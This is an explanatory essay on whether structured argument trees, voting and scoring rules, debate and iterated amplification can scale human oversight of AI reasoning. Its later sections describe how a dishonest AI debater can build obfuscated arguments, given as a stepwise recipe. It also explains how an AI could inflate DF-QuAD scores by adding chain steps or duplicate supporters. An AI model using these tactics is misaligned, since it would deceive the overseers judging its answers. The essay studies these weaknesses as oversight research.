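# Whether structured argument trees can scale human oversight of AI reasoning

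## Argument trees and the oversight problem

An argument tree lays out reasoning with a conclusion at the root and the claims for and against it branching off below. Each of those claims can have its own claims for and against it. In some proposals for supervising advanced AI systems, AI systems supply the claims and people judge the tree, or small parts of it. The hope is that people can tell, one step at a time, whether the reasoning behind an answer is sound, even if they couldn't have worked out the answer themselves.

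Suppose a person asks an AI system whether there is life on Mars, and the system replies that there isn't. A small tree for that answer could look like this:

- There is no life on Mars. *(the answer)*
  - The atmosphere of Mars is in a stable equilibrium. *(supports the answer)*
  - If there were life on Mars, its atmosphere would not be in a stable equilibrium. *(supports the answer)*
    - A few microbes deep underground would change the atmosphere too little for anyone to notice. *(attacks the claim above it)*
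      - Even a few microbes would give off gases that build up over millions of years. *(attacks the objection)*

The two supporting claims are an example from Hitchcock's *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014); the objection and the reply are additions for illustration. Each line is a node, which is one claim in the tree. A node supports another if its truth would be a reason to accept the other, and attacks the other if its truth would be a reason to doubt it. The reply at the bottom attacks the objection and so helps the answer indirectly. Support varies in strength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), premises (the claims offered in support of a conclusion) may guarantee the conclusion, make it more probable or merely make it more acceptable. An argument map is any diagram or outline that shows claims and their relations, and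 the tree is the most common kind.

The two supporting claims work only together, because a stable atmosphere is evidence about life only when combined with a claim about what life does to atmospheres. Logicians call such premises "linked". If the system had also pointed out that no lander has found a living organism, that would have been an independent, or "convergent", reason, and it would keep whatever force it has even if the atmospheric argument failed. Anyone checking a tree needs to know which kind of support they are looking at, because one false premise usually defeats a linked argument entirely. There are exceptions. When Hitchcock adds the false premise that Mars is an asteroid to the Mars argument, the conclusion follows just as well as before. Hitchcock also thinks that for some arguments there may be no fact of the matter about whether the premises are linked, so two careful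 people could draw the same passage as two different trees.

### What a tree offers an overseer

One way to get an AI system to do what people want is to ask people, during training, which of its behaviours are safe and useful. Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving pointed out in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) that this requires people to recognise good behaviour when they see it. They gave two examples where that could fail, an agent working in computer security and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots. An overseer who can't produce an answer can sometimes still check it, as when a customer who can't write a program runs it to see whether it works. Methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers are called scalable oversight, and they have to handle the harder cases, in which the overseer can neither produce the answer nor fully check it.

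A tree might help by making each check small. Someone who knows no planetary chemistry can't assess the answer about Mars directly, but could look up whether the atmosphere is stable. This works only if the nodes are easier to judge than the whole. It would fail against an obfuscated argument, which is a large false argument whose flaw neither side can find with reasonable effort.

Gaps also become easier to see. *The MIT Collaboratorium* (Klein, 2007) argued that a map shows at a glance which issues people have explored in depth and which they have barely touched, so contributors can fill in what is missing. *The medium is the message* (Klein and Majdoubi, 2024) gives the examples of a question with no answers and an answer with no arguments. But such a gap shows up only beneath a node that somebody has already written. The Mars tree has no branch about what rovers have found in the rocks,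 and nothing in its layout marks the absence. Klein's partial remedy was to have users classify each argument by type and then prompt them with the standard questions for that type. Someone who appealed to authority, for instance, would be asked whether the authority is an expert on the topic and whether they have a conflict of interest.

Argument trees also show where people disagree. Someone raising the objection about microbes accepts that the atmosphere is stable and rejects only the claim about what life would do to it, so an overseer short of time knows where to look. But overseers risk reading too much into nodes that nobody has attacked, since perhaps nobody has checked them. *Reason against the machine?* (2022), a review of 85 publications on the design of online deliberation platforms, warns that the lack of a rebuttal does not make an argument sound.

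Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or an AI model, gives the verdict. Amodei and Irving illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The dispute is now about passport processing times, which the traveller can judge much better than the merits of every destination on Earth. A debate therefore follows one path down a tree of possible arguments that may be far too large for anyone to read, and the judge rules on the claim at the end of that path. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer without an opponent. The OpenAI researchers who proposed debate acknowledged that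 people may simply be poor judges, even of the simplest disputed facts, because they lack the ability or believe what they want to believe.

Instead of holding a contest, decomposition splits a question into subquestions, has people or AI systems answer or check them separately, and then combines the results. In the Mars example, one helper might establish what the atmosphere consists of, and another what living things do to the gases around them. A third, who has seen neither piece of work, decides what the two findings jointly imply. No one has to understand the whole, but someone has to choose the subquestions. If these leave out something important, the final answer can be wrong even when every part is correct.

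### From Toulmin's model to Kialo

Argument diagrams date back to at least 1826, when Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic* recommended drawing arguments as trees. In 1950, the philosopher Monroe Beardsley's textbook taught students to number the statements in a passage and join them with arrows. Beardsley's diagrams could not show a challenge to an arrow itself, that is, to whether one statement supports another. Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) added a way to do this. In Toulmin's model, a claim rests on data, and a warrant explains why data of that sort bear on the claim. The warrant may need backing of its own, and a rebuttal gives the circumstances in which the step from data to claim fails. In the Mars tree, the warrant is the claim about what life does to an atmosphere.

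Toulmin's model analyzes a single argument. A group making a decision more often has an open question and several candidate answers, and Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel devised the issue-based information system (IBIS) for that situation around 1970. An IBIS map starts with a question, called an issue. Possible answers, called ideas, go beneath it, each with arguments for and against. This puts rival answers side by side, though whoever words the question decides much of what can count as an answer. For a long time, argument maps were mostly used in meetings, where a facilitator drew the map while the others talked. According to Klein, attempts to work over the internet without a facilitator had involved about ten people per task.

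In 2007 Mark Klein, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the Collaboratorium, a system meant to let thousands of people build an argument map together. It used four kinds of article taken from IBIS: issues, ideas, pros and cons. Users could discuss an article on its own discussion page, as on Wikipedia, or write a new article and attach it to the relevant part of the map. Each article was to make one point that appeared nowhere else on the map. Users could score an article for quality, meaning whether it was clear and well referenced, and could separately vote for the ideas they preferred. Klein also proposed comparing each user's scores and votes, so that someone who voted for an idea but rated the arguments against it highly would learn of the mismatch and perhaps reconsider.

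Klein later renamed the system the Deliberatorium and described its routine on the website Management Innovation eXchange. Authors break their contributions into single points and place each one in the map. Only moderators can see a new post until one of them confirms that it follows the map's rules, and they are supposed to check its form, not its content. People who disagree with a post must add a counterargument rather than edit the post to weaken it. Ratings appear without the raters' names. The version that Klein and Majdoubi describe also has entries for the criteria a good answer should meet. Its users rate questions and criteria by importance, answers by quality, and arguments by strength. All this takes effort, and Klein saw early on that the person who makes the effort is often not the one who benefits, since a tidy map mostly helps later readers.

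Kialo, a commercial debate website, requires less of its users. A discussion opens with a thesis, participants post pros and cons under it, and every pro or con can receive its own pros and cons, to any depth (Chaudoin, Shapiro and Tingley, 2017, *Revolutionizing Teaching and Research with a Structured Debate Platform*). A discussion can also have several theses, one for each candidate answer. Users can flag a claim that is unclear, repeats another, makes more than one point or has no logical connection to the claim above it, according to *Marking a Claim for Review*, a help page for the classroom edition, Kialo Edu. Participants who have only the role of "suggester" can't post directly, and other participants see their suggestions only once an owner or administrator of the discussion accepts them (Kialo Edu, 2022, *Suggesting Claims*). One claim can also appear in several places at once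 (Kialo Edu, *Moving/Linking a Claim*), so a Kialo map need not be a strict tree.

Kialo users rate claims by what the site calls impact. Kialo Edu's *About Voting* tells them to score each claim from 0 to 4 for its effect on the claim directly above it, based on how convincing and how relevant it is. The page writes impact as veracity plus relevance, but it also says that a true claim with little relevance has little impact, which sounds more like a product than a sum. Either way, a low score doesn't show whether veracity or relevance was lacking. Users rate a thesis on veracity alone because it has no claim above it. Voting is off until someone in charge of the discussion turns it on, and everyone can then see everyone's votes unless an administrator hides them. Kialo Edu recommends hiding votes to stop students from voting "with the crowd".

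*Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022) observes that few argument-mapping systems have reached audiences even in the thousands, and that Kialo, to be easy and appealing at scale, simplified its notion of argument structure until little flexibility remained. One thing that can be lost is the link between premises that support a conclusion only together. If the stable atmosphere of Mars is entered on Kialo as a separate pro, a voter has to decide whether to score it alone, in which case it is irrelevant, or together with a linked premise that may be in a different box. The format has still caught on in teaching, and Rutgers' *Canvas Release* (2025) announced that the university had added Kialo Edu to its course software.

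### Two expectations and three outcomes

Klein expected structure to help a crowd find the strongest case. Because each point appears once, in its logical place, nobody can win by repetition, and a good argument added late still appears next to the ones it competes with. People who would never read each other's blogs see their arguments side by side. Many readers check each claim, and ratings highlight the better ones.

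The rival expectation is that a tree locks in whatever framing came first, meaning the choice of question, options and top-level branches, which determines what later claims can be about. Klein's design gives some grounds for this worry. A small group of experts would have drawn up a "skeleton" map for everyone else to flesh out and, if necessary, modify. The design would also have shown busy parts of the map in larger type, which Klein expected to draw still more posts to them. Klein welcomed this self-reinforcing effect as a way to get the crowd to settle on one map, but also saw a danger of premature convergence, in which people argue over which idea to choose before they have enough ideas. Entrenchment occurs when the final verdict depends on what people said or voted first, beyond what the content of those contributions warrants.

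Chaudoin and colleagues asked whether the arguments people make first steer a debate, or whether better ones gain prominence whenever they are added. They reported no results, but the framing experiments they suggested hint that both could be true. For example, one thesis might be that the United States should have universal healthcare, and another that it should provide universal healthcare through a single-payer system. Under the second thesis, a crowd might do an excellent job of finding the best arguments about single-payer insurance but never compare it with other routes to universal coverage. When an AI system builds the tree, it also chooses the framing.

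To find out which expectation is right, a study has to distinguish agreement, discussion quality and correctness, which studies of structured argument often conflate. Agreement is the easiest to measure, by counting votes or checking whether opinions have moved closer, but a group can agree on something false. *Reason against the machine?* collects ideals of good discussion from the literature, including giving reasons, treating others with respect, hearing a range of views and having an equal chance to speak. Klein and Majdoubi measured toxicity, one aspect of discussion quality, and found about half as many highly toxic posts on the Deliberatorium as on an ordinary forum (Klein holds stock in a company that sells an earlier version of the software). The participants were discussing newspaper articles on subjects such as vaccine hesitancy and nostalgia in Britain, and there was no answer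 key against which to check their conclusions.

An overseer of an AI system needs correctness most, and only ground truth can measure it. Ground truth is the correct answer, which the experimenter knows and uses to score a verdict. Without it, nobody can detect over-trust, which is accepting an AI system's answer or reasoning when it is wrong. Much of what people discuss on argument maps has no ground truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates theoretical arguments, which support a claim that someone could verify, from practical ones, which justify a course of action. The standard topics for these tools, such as climate policy and healthcare, are largely practical. Even the question about Mars would be useless in an experiment today, since no experimenter knows the answer.

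Experimenters who want to measure correctness pick questions they can already answer and withhold some information from the judge. In their first tests, OpenAI's researchers openly used this gap in knowledge between the debaters and the judge as a stand-in for a gap in ability. The stand-in is workable but imperfect, because a judge who hasn't seen a document could still understand it if shown it.

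## How judgements on single claims combine into a verdict

After judges have assessed every node of an argument tree, someone still has to choose a rule for combining their judgements into a verdict on the root. Two reasonable rules can produce opposite verdicts from the same judgements, even when every judge reasons flawlessly.

### Three judges and two premises

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use the example of a three-judge court hearing a breach of contract case. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The judges see it like this:

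| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the premises and then draws the conclusion, but not if it votes on liability directly. This problem, called the discursive dilemma, arises because different pairs of judges make up the majorities for the two premises, and only Judge 3 belongs to both.

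With three premises, majority votes on each premise can even approve a conclusion that every voter rejects. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so a vote on the premises would approve it.

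A better voting rule won't remove the problem. List and Pettit considered rules that accept any combination of consistent individual views, treat all judges alike, and settle every claim in the same way, using only the votes on that claim. They proved that no such rule can guarantee a group view that takes a side on every claim, never contradicts itself, and includes whatever follows from the claims it accepts. Rules that require a two-thirds majority or unanimity are rules of this kind, so they fail too.

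Every way to avoid contradictions has a drawback. A group can give one member the authority to settle conflicts, or it can require a very large majority. With *k* claims, accepting only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the judges support rules out contradictions. In a tree with 20 claims, more than 95% of the judges would have to support a claim, which would leave most disputed nodes undecided.

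Another solution is to vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow, as people would naturally do with an argument tree. But List and Pettit point out that no claim is naturally a premise, and that one person's conclusion may be another's premise. For example, someone who had seen a Martian microbe under a microscope should infer that one of the claims about the atmosphere is false. If judgements pass only from the branches to the root, people can't make that inference within the tree, and whoever draws the tree has decided the direction of the reasoning.

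### Which vote finds the truth more often

When the question has a correct answer, the two voting procedures can be compared on accuracy. Bovens and Rabinowicz do this in *Democracy and Argument* using Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem applies to an odd number of judges who err independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. A majority of them is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of judges grows.

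If three such judges are each right 70% of the time on each premise, all three are right about a premise with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. When both premises are true, premise voting reaches the right conclusion if both majorities are right, which happens about 61% of the time (0.784 × 0.784). In conclusion voting, a judge accepts the conclusion only after accepting both premises, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. At least two of the three judges do so about 49% of the time.

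Things change if a premise is false, because a judge can then reach the right verdict by mistake. Suppose there was no valid contract, though the behaviour would have breached one. A judge wrongly finds the defendant liable only by being wrong about the contract and right about the breach, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The other 79% of the time the judge's verdict is correct, and a majority of three such judges is correct 89% of the time. Premise voting goes wrong when the majority errs on the contract and is right about the breach (0.216 × 0.784, or 17%), so it is correct 83% of the time. The same method covers the case in which both premises are false:

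| | Premise voting correct | Conclusion voting correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 61% | 49% |
| One premise false | 83% | 89% |
| Both premises false | 95% | 98% |

If each premise is as likely to be true as false, premise voting and conclusion voting are almost equally accurate, at about 81% each. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that premise voting is more accurate over most of the range, but that conclusion voting tends to be more accurate when there are few judges, the judges are not very competent and the conclusion is probably false.

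Conclusion voting outperforms premise voting only when correct verdicts reached through mistakes about the premises are counted. If a verdict counts only when the majority behind it got both premises right, premise voting scores 61% and conclusion voting 49% in every row of the table. An overseer who wants to know where an AI system's reasoning went wrong therefore has good reason to prefer premise voting. But conclusion voting accepts false conclusions less often, and when the conclusion is that a system is safe to release, that may matter more than the good arguments it rejects. Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open how the harms of the two kinds of error should affect the choice.

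Adding judges helps premise voting much more than conclusion voting. With 101 judges who are each right about a premise 70% of the time, premise voting is almost always correct. But if both premises are true, conclusion voting is correct only about 42% of the time, worse than with three judges, because each judge is slightly more likely to reject the conclusion than to accept it. More judges help to get a true conclusion accepted only if each judge has a better than even chance of getting every premise right. This requires about 71% accuracy on each premise when there are two premises, and nearly 97% when there are 20.

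These figures depend on the judges making independent errors. According to Bovens and Rabinowicz, some shared influence does little harm as long as opinion leaders don't have too much influence. But three judges who always made the same mistakes would be right about a premise 70% of the time, no better than one judge. Several copies of the same AI model, or several people misled by the same persuasive node, could make nearly the same mistakes. Pooling the votes of a panel that judges an AI debate raises the same problem.

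Under premise voting, the verdict can also depend on how far down the tree the judges vote. In a simplified version of an example from Bovens and Rabinowicz, a contract is valid if the parties either signed it or agreed to it orally. Judge 1 thinks they signed, Judge 2 thinks they agreed orally, and Judge 3 thinks they did neither. The court finds the contract valid by two to one if it votes directly on validity, but if it votes separately on signing and oral agreement, it rejects each by two to one and the contract is ruled invalid. Conclusion voting avoids this problem, and it gives judges no reason to vote against a premise they think is true to block a conclusion they dislike. Its drawback is that nobody can see whether the judges considered the premises.

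### Long chains and separate lines of support

A chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is less likely to be right the longer it gets. If each of 20 steps is right with probability 0.98, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 100 steps it is 13%. Being 95% sure of all 20 steps requires being about 99.7% sure of each.

The 67% figure is the chance that every step is sound, and the conclusion might still be true when a step fails. This chance also depends on how errors cluster. If they all occur together, the chain is sound 98% of the time, and if no two ever occur together, only 60%. Clustering therefore makes a chain more likely to be sound, although it makes a vote less useful.

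*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes this problem in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks rested on independent claims that all had to be true. The paper found that this required very high confidence in the claims at the bottom of the argument, and conjectured that this would be hard to achieve, especially for claims about uncertain future events. It suggested that supporting the same claim with several different sub-arguments might help.

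Separate lines of support can make a conclusion more secure. Suppose either of two arguments would be enough to establish a conclusion, and each has a 20% chance of being unsound. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 4%, and adding a third argument of the same kind lowers the chance that all three are unsound to 0.8%. Safety engineers call such a combination a multi-legged argument. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* compares it to building two different versions of a system so that one can work when the other fails.

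The benefit of extra arguments shrinks quickly if the arguments share an assumption. If each of two arguments still has a 20% chance of being unsound, but half of that chance comes from one shared assumption, both are unsound about 11% of the time. Adding more arguments that rest on the same assumption cannot bring the chance that all of them are unsound below 10%. An overseer therefore has to know which assumptions the arguments share to judge how much protection the extra ones give.

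### Scoring a tree with numbers

List and Pettit's judges can only accept or reject a claim. In a bipolar argumentation framework, which is a set of claims linked by attack and support, every claim can instead have a score between 0 and 1. Each claim starts with a base score, which is its strength before considering its supporters and attackers, and a rule then adjusts the score to account for them.

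One widely used rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, by Rago, Toni and colleagues, introduced it to replace an earlier rule for scoring IBIS maps. Under the earlier rule, a claim with very strong attackers and no supporters could score 0, then jump to a fairly high score when someone added one very weak supporter.

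As *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets it out, DF-QuAD first combines the scores *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₖ of a claim's supporters into one supporting force:

*v*⁺ = 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂) … (1 − *x*ₖ)

It combines the attackers into an attacking force, *v*⁻, in the same way. A claim without supporters has a supporting force of 0, and likewise for attackers. If *b* is the base score, the final score is:

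- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*v*⁺ − *v*⁻) when support is at least as strong as attack
- *b* − *b*(*v*⁻ − *v*⁺) when attack is stronger

The calculation starts with the claims at the bottom, which keep their base scores, and works up to the root. A claim with a base score of 0.5, one supporter at 0.6 and one attacker at 0.4 gets a final score of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6.

Base scores can come from votes. In *Quantitative Argumentation Debates with Votes for Opinion Polling*, a claim starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 as more people vote for it and falls towards 0 as more vote against it. If eight of ten people vote for a claim and two stay neutral, its base score is 0.9. If five vote for it and five against, its score is 0.5, the same as if all ten had stayed neutral, so disagreement and ignorance can produce the same score. This method can also count a reason twice. A voter who finds a supporting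 claim convincing may vote for both that claim and the one above it, and DF-QuAD then adds the support to a base score that already includes it. This double counting is deliberate, on the assumption that votes backed by reasons should weigh more.

DF-QuAD scores are not probabilities, and other rules can score the same claim differently. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, score a claim with a base score of 0.5, one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.19, while two rival rules give 0.37 and 0.41. (They also report 0.62 for a fourth rule, but the formula they print for it gives about 0.35.) They also object that once one attacker has the maximum score of 1, DF-QuAD ignores any others, and that it treats supporters the same way. If a claim has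 one supporter and ten attackers, all scoring 1, the combined support and combined attack both equal 1, so the claim keeps its base score, just as it would with one attacker.

DF-QuAD also treats every supporter as a separate reason, which is a more serious problem for overseers. The two claims about the Martian atmosphere are linked, so the argument fails if either is false. Suppose the claim that the atmosphere is stable scores 0.9, and objections have cut the claim about what life would do to it down to 0.1. DF-QuAD combines them into a supporting force of 0.91, which raises a conclusion's score from a base of 0.5 to about 0.96. But if those scores were independent probabilities, the chance that both claims were true would be only 9%. Putting both premises in one node would fix the arithmetic, but the judge would then have a bigger claim to check.

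DF-QuAD has the same problem with chains of claims. In a chain of 20 claims, each with a base score of 0.5 and each supporting the next, the scores run 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and the last is above 0.999999. If these were steps that all had to hold, each with an even chance of being right, the whole chain would hold about once in a million times. DF-QuAD makes sense when each claim has some strength of its own and the claims below it only add to that strength. If it is applied to a chain of necessary steps, an AI system could raise the score of its answer by spelling out more steps.

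### Duplicates, shared evidence and lost context

Repeating a supporting argument also raises a claim's score. In the example with one supporter at 0.6 and one attacker at 0.4, if someone enters the supporter again in different words, the supporting force rises from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The claim's score rises from 0.6 to 0.72, though the copy adds no new information. Further copies push the score towards 0.8. If someone duplicates the attacker instead, the score drops from 0.6 to 0.48. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores AI-written arguments with a similar rule and labels a claim true if it scores above 0.5. In such a system, duplicating the attacker would reverse the verdict.

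The obvious remedy is to merge duplicates, which the moderators of a map can do by hand. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) automates this for arguments written by AI models by measuring how similar the texts are and leaving out any argument too close to one already in the tree. Merging works when one argument simply rewords another, but many arguments overlap only in part.

*Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*, by Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, gives an example from an online debate about whether people must die. One participant argues that nobody has lived to 150, so we shouldn't expect to without dramatic medical discoveries. Another argues that everyone in history has died and few people are alive by comparison, so the possibility of immortality keeps shrinking. A third replies that a possibility approaching zero still isn't zero. This reply answers only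 the second argument, but if someone had merged the first two, it would count against both.

Amgoud and colleagues therefore keep similar arguments separate and count the part they share only once. Comparing arguments in pairs is not enough to do this, because two sets of three arguments can both share one premise per pair while one set uses six premises in total and the other uses seven. The set with seven brings more evidence. It is also unclear how a weak near-copy of a strong attacker should count. If scores reflect the credibility of sources, the strong version should keep its full force. If they reflect votes, Amgoud and colleagues think averaging the two may be better, in which case adding a weak attack helps the claim under attack.

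Two arguments can also look different but rest on the same evidence. Suppose one argument is that a drug is safe because few patients in a trial had side effects, and another is that it is safe because few patients in the same trial dropped out. A filter for similar wording may well keep both. In a strict tree, each node has only one parent, so the trial has to appear twice, as if there had been two trials. In a graph, a single node for the trial can support both arguments, so anyone who discredits the trial has to do so only once.

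DF-QuAD still counts the trial twice when the arguments are drawn as a graph. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) explains that a claim's score under rules of this kind depends only on its own base score and on its attackers and supporters. When DF-QuAD scores the claim that the drug is safe, it uses the scores of the two arguments and ignores their common source.

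Context gets lost as well. Suppose an argument about life on Mars includes the claim "life changes the atmosphere of its planet", supported by the observation that plants on Earth keep the air full of oxygen. A reader may accept both, and agree that the observation supports the claim, but still think that neither is very relevant to Mars, where the only life might be a few microbes underground. The objection is to the step from the general claim to Mars, and a tree in which people can attack only nodes has no place for it. Toulmin's rebuttals would provide one. Without them, someone has to rewrite the general claim so that it is explicitly about Mars, and the plants on Earth may then no longer support it.

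Bayesian networks, which are graphs whose links represent probabilities, offer a more thorough remedy. They let one piece of evidence bear on several claims without counting as several pieces. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and two experts each give a report that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. If both experts are repeating the same study, the second report adds nothing and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. *A Genomewide Functional Network for the Laboratory Mouse* describes this problem in two genetic databases that overlapped heavily. Treating them as independent made the evidence look too strong, so the researchers merged them.

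A network can also separate whether a report is credible from whether the event it describes matters to the conclusion, while a single score combines the two. *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence* makes this distinction. People can handle shared evidence sensibly when they can see that it is shared. In research that *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* draws on, adults judged a majority's opinion much as a Bayesian model would when it was clear whether the majority's members had all seen the same evidence or each had their own.

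The person building a Bayesian network still has to supply the probabilities. If a claim depends on ten others that may each be true or false, they need a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations, unless they make simplifying assumptions. They can also include only the dependences they know about. If an AI system cites two articles without mentioning that both come from the same press release, the network will count the press release twice, just as a tree would.

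## What theory says about checking only part of a tree

Voting and scoring rules such as DF-QuAD need a judgement on every node. Debate is meant to reach the verdict that the whole tree supports while showing the judge very little of it. The OpenAI researchers who proposed it reasoned that when two strong opponents pick a line of argument, their choice is evidence about all the lines they passed over. They compared this to Go, where an amateur can't evaluate professional moves but can count the score at the end of one game and make a decent guess at which professional is stronger.

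### One path through 729 leaves

A tree that goes down six levels, with every claim resting on three others that must all be true, has 3⁶ = 729 claims at the bottom, called leaves, and 1,093 claims altogether. Papers on debate usually name the two AI systems Alice and Bob. Alice asserts the root, the claim at the top, and gives three claims in support. Bob disputes one of them, Alice supports that one with three more, and after six rounds they reach a leaf. The judge rules on that leaf after seeing only 18 of the 1,092 supporting claims.

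If the root is false, no three true claims can jointly establish it, so at least one of Alice's three is false, and Bob disputes that one. The same holds at every level, so the debate ends at a false leaf and Alice loses. If the root is true and Alice uses only true claims, every path ends at a true leaf and Alice wins. The judge has to judge the final leaf correctly and notice if three claims wouldn't establish the one above them.

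The saving depends entirely on Bob choosing well. If only one leaf is false and Bob picks at random, the debate has a 1 in 729 chance of reaching that leaf.

In the general version, both debaters choose their statements freely. OpenAI researchers proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many steps, solves the problem. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A polynomial-time judge working alone can solve only the problems in P, and a judge who checks a single proposed solution can handle those in NP. As far as anyone knows, both classes are much smaller than PSPACE.

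For example, Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them are below half a million. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, and Bob says which half. They repeat this on the half Bob picks, and after twenty halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

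The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. OpenAI's researchers called such results "analogies only". They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie, and treated this as something to test in each setting.

Neither the proof nor the later theorems about debate rely on unproved conjectures about which problems are hard, so new results in complexity theory can't overturn them. But such results could make a theorem pointless. For example, if P turned out to equal PSPACE, the judge could answer every PSPACE question alone.

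### Amplification: a person splits and combines

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, a method without an opponent, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). It is a form of decomposition in which copies of an AI model answer the subquestions and a person does the rest. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model answers the subquestions in the next round.

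| | Debate | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the question? | A debater | A person |
| Who answers the parts? | The same debater | Copies of the model |
| Who combines the answers? | Nobody; the rules carry the ruling on one leaf back to the root | The person |
| Who looks for errors? | The opposing debater | The person, while combining |

Suppose the model can answer the leaf questions in the 729-leaf tree. After one round of training, it can answer questions that depend on three leaves, after two rounds questions that depend on nine, and after six rounds the root question. The person never combines more than three answers at a time. This works only if training reproduces the combined answers accurately at every level, because a mistake near the bottom becomes an input to the answers above it. It also assumes that people can split and combine questions well, which experiments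 have to establish.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

The assumption that debaters play optimally turned out to be a weak point. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a series of debates between people, before human judges, on physics problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The researchers repeatedly changed the rules to stop tricks that dishonest debaters found. When debaters dodged questions, the researchers made them state explicit claims. When debaters shifted the meaning of earlier statements, the researchers added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know which way the debate went.

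One trick survived all the changes. Barnes and Christiano give roughly this recipe for it:

1. Start with the answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the claim is substantial enough to support the answer if it is assumed to be true, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
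4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Do the same for the new claim, and keep going.

After many repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything. If the answer is wrong and ten such claims each have an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is less than one in a thousand. Both debaters can therefore be confident that there is a flaw, but neither knows where it is.

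In the 729-leaf tree with one false leaf, an honest Bob can then only guess which leaf is false, so the judge nearly always checks a true one. A judge checking leaves at random would have to check 693 of the 729 to have a 95% chance of finding the false one. The judge also can't take Bob's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, sound argument.

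Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. A standard test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor RSA-2048. A fast way to factor large numbers would invalidate this example, but the general problem would remain. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate, because an honest debater could point out that factoring is much harder than checking the proof of a primality test. They found the physics arguments harder to distinguish from honest ones.

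They published example trees but no success rates, so the debates show that the trick can work but not how often. The honest trees they published for comparison were also hard to judge. They already had around 30 nodes with less than half of each tree expanded, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano saw the problem as a limit on amplification as well as debate. They concluded that if debaters are restricted to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which have a written proof that a checker can verify in polynomial time using random choices. Experts know many things they couldn't prove to a layperson in this way, because their confidence comes from having seen many similar cases.

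### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accepted that limit and looked for the best protocol within it. In the simplest version, Alice writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob goes through all of it and names one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any flaw because he can check every step in about the time Alice took to write them.

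Their theorem for this version covers any question that a procedure can decide in *T* steps, some of which may ask for a human judgement on a text of length *l*. There is then a debate with cross-examination in which:

- the honest debater does O(*T* log *T*) work;
- the judge does O(*l* log *T*) work and asks for O(1) human judgements;
- the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

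O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of", so O(1) is a number that doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

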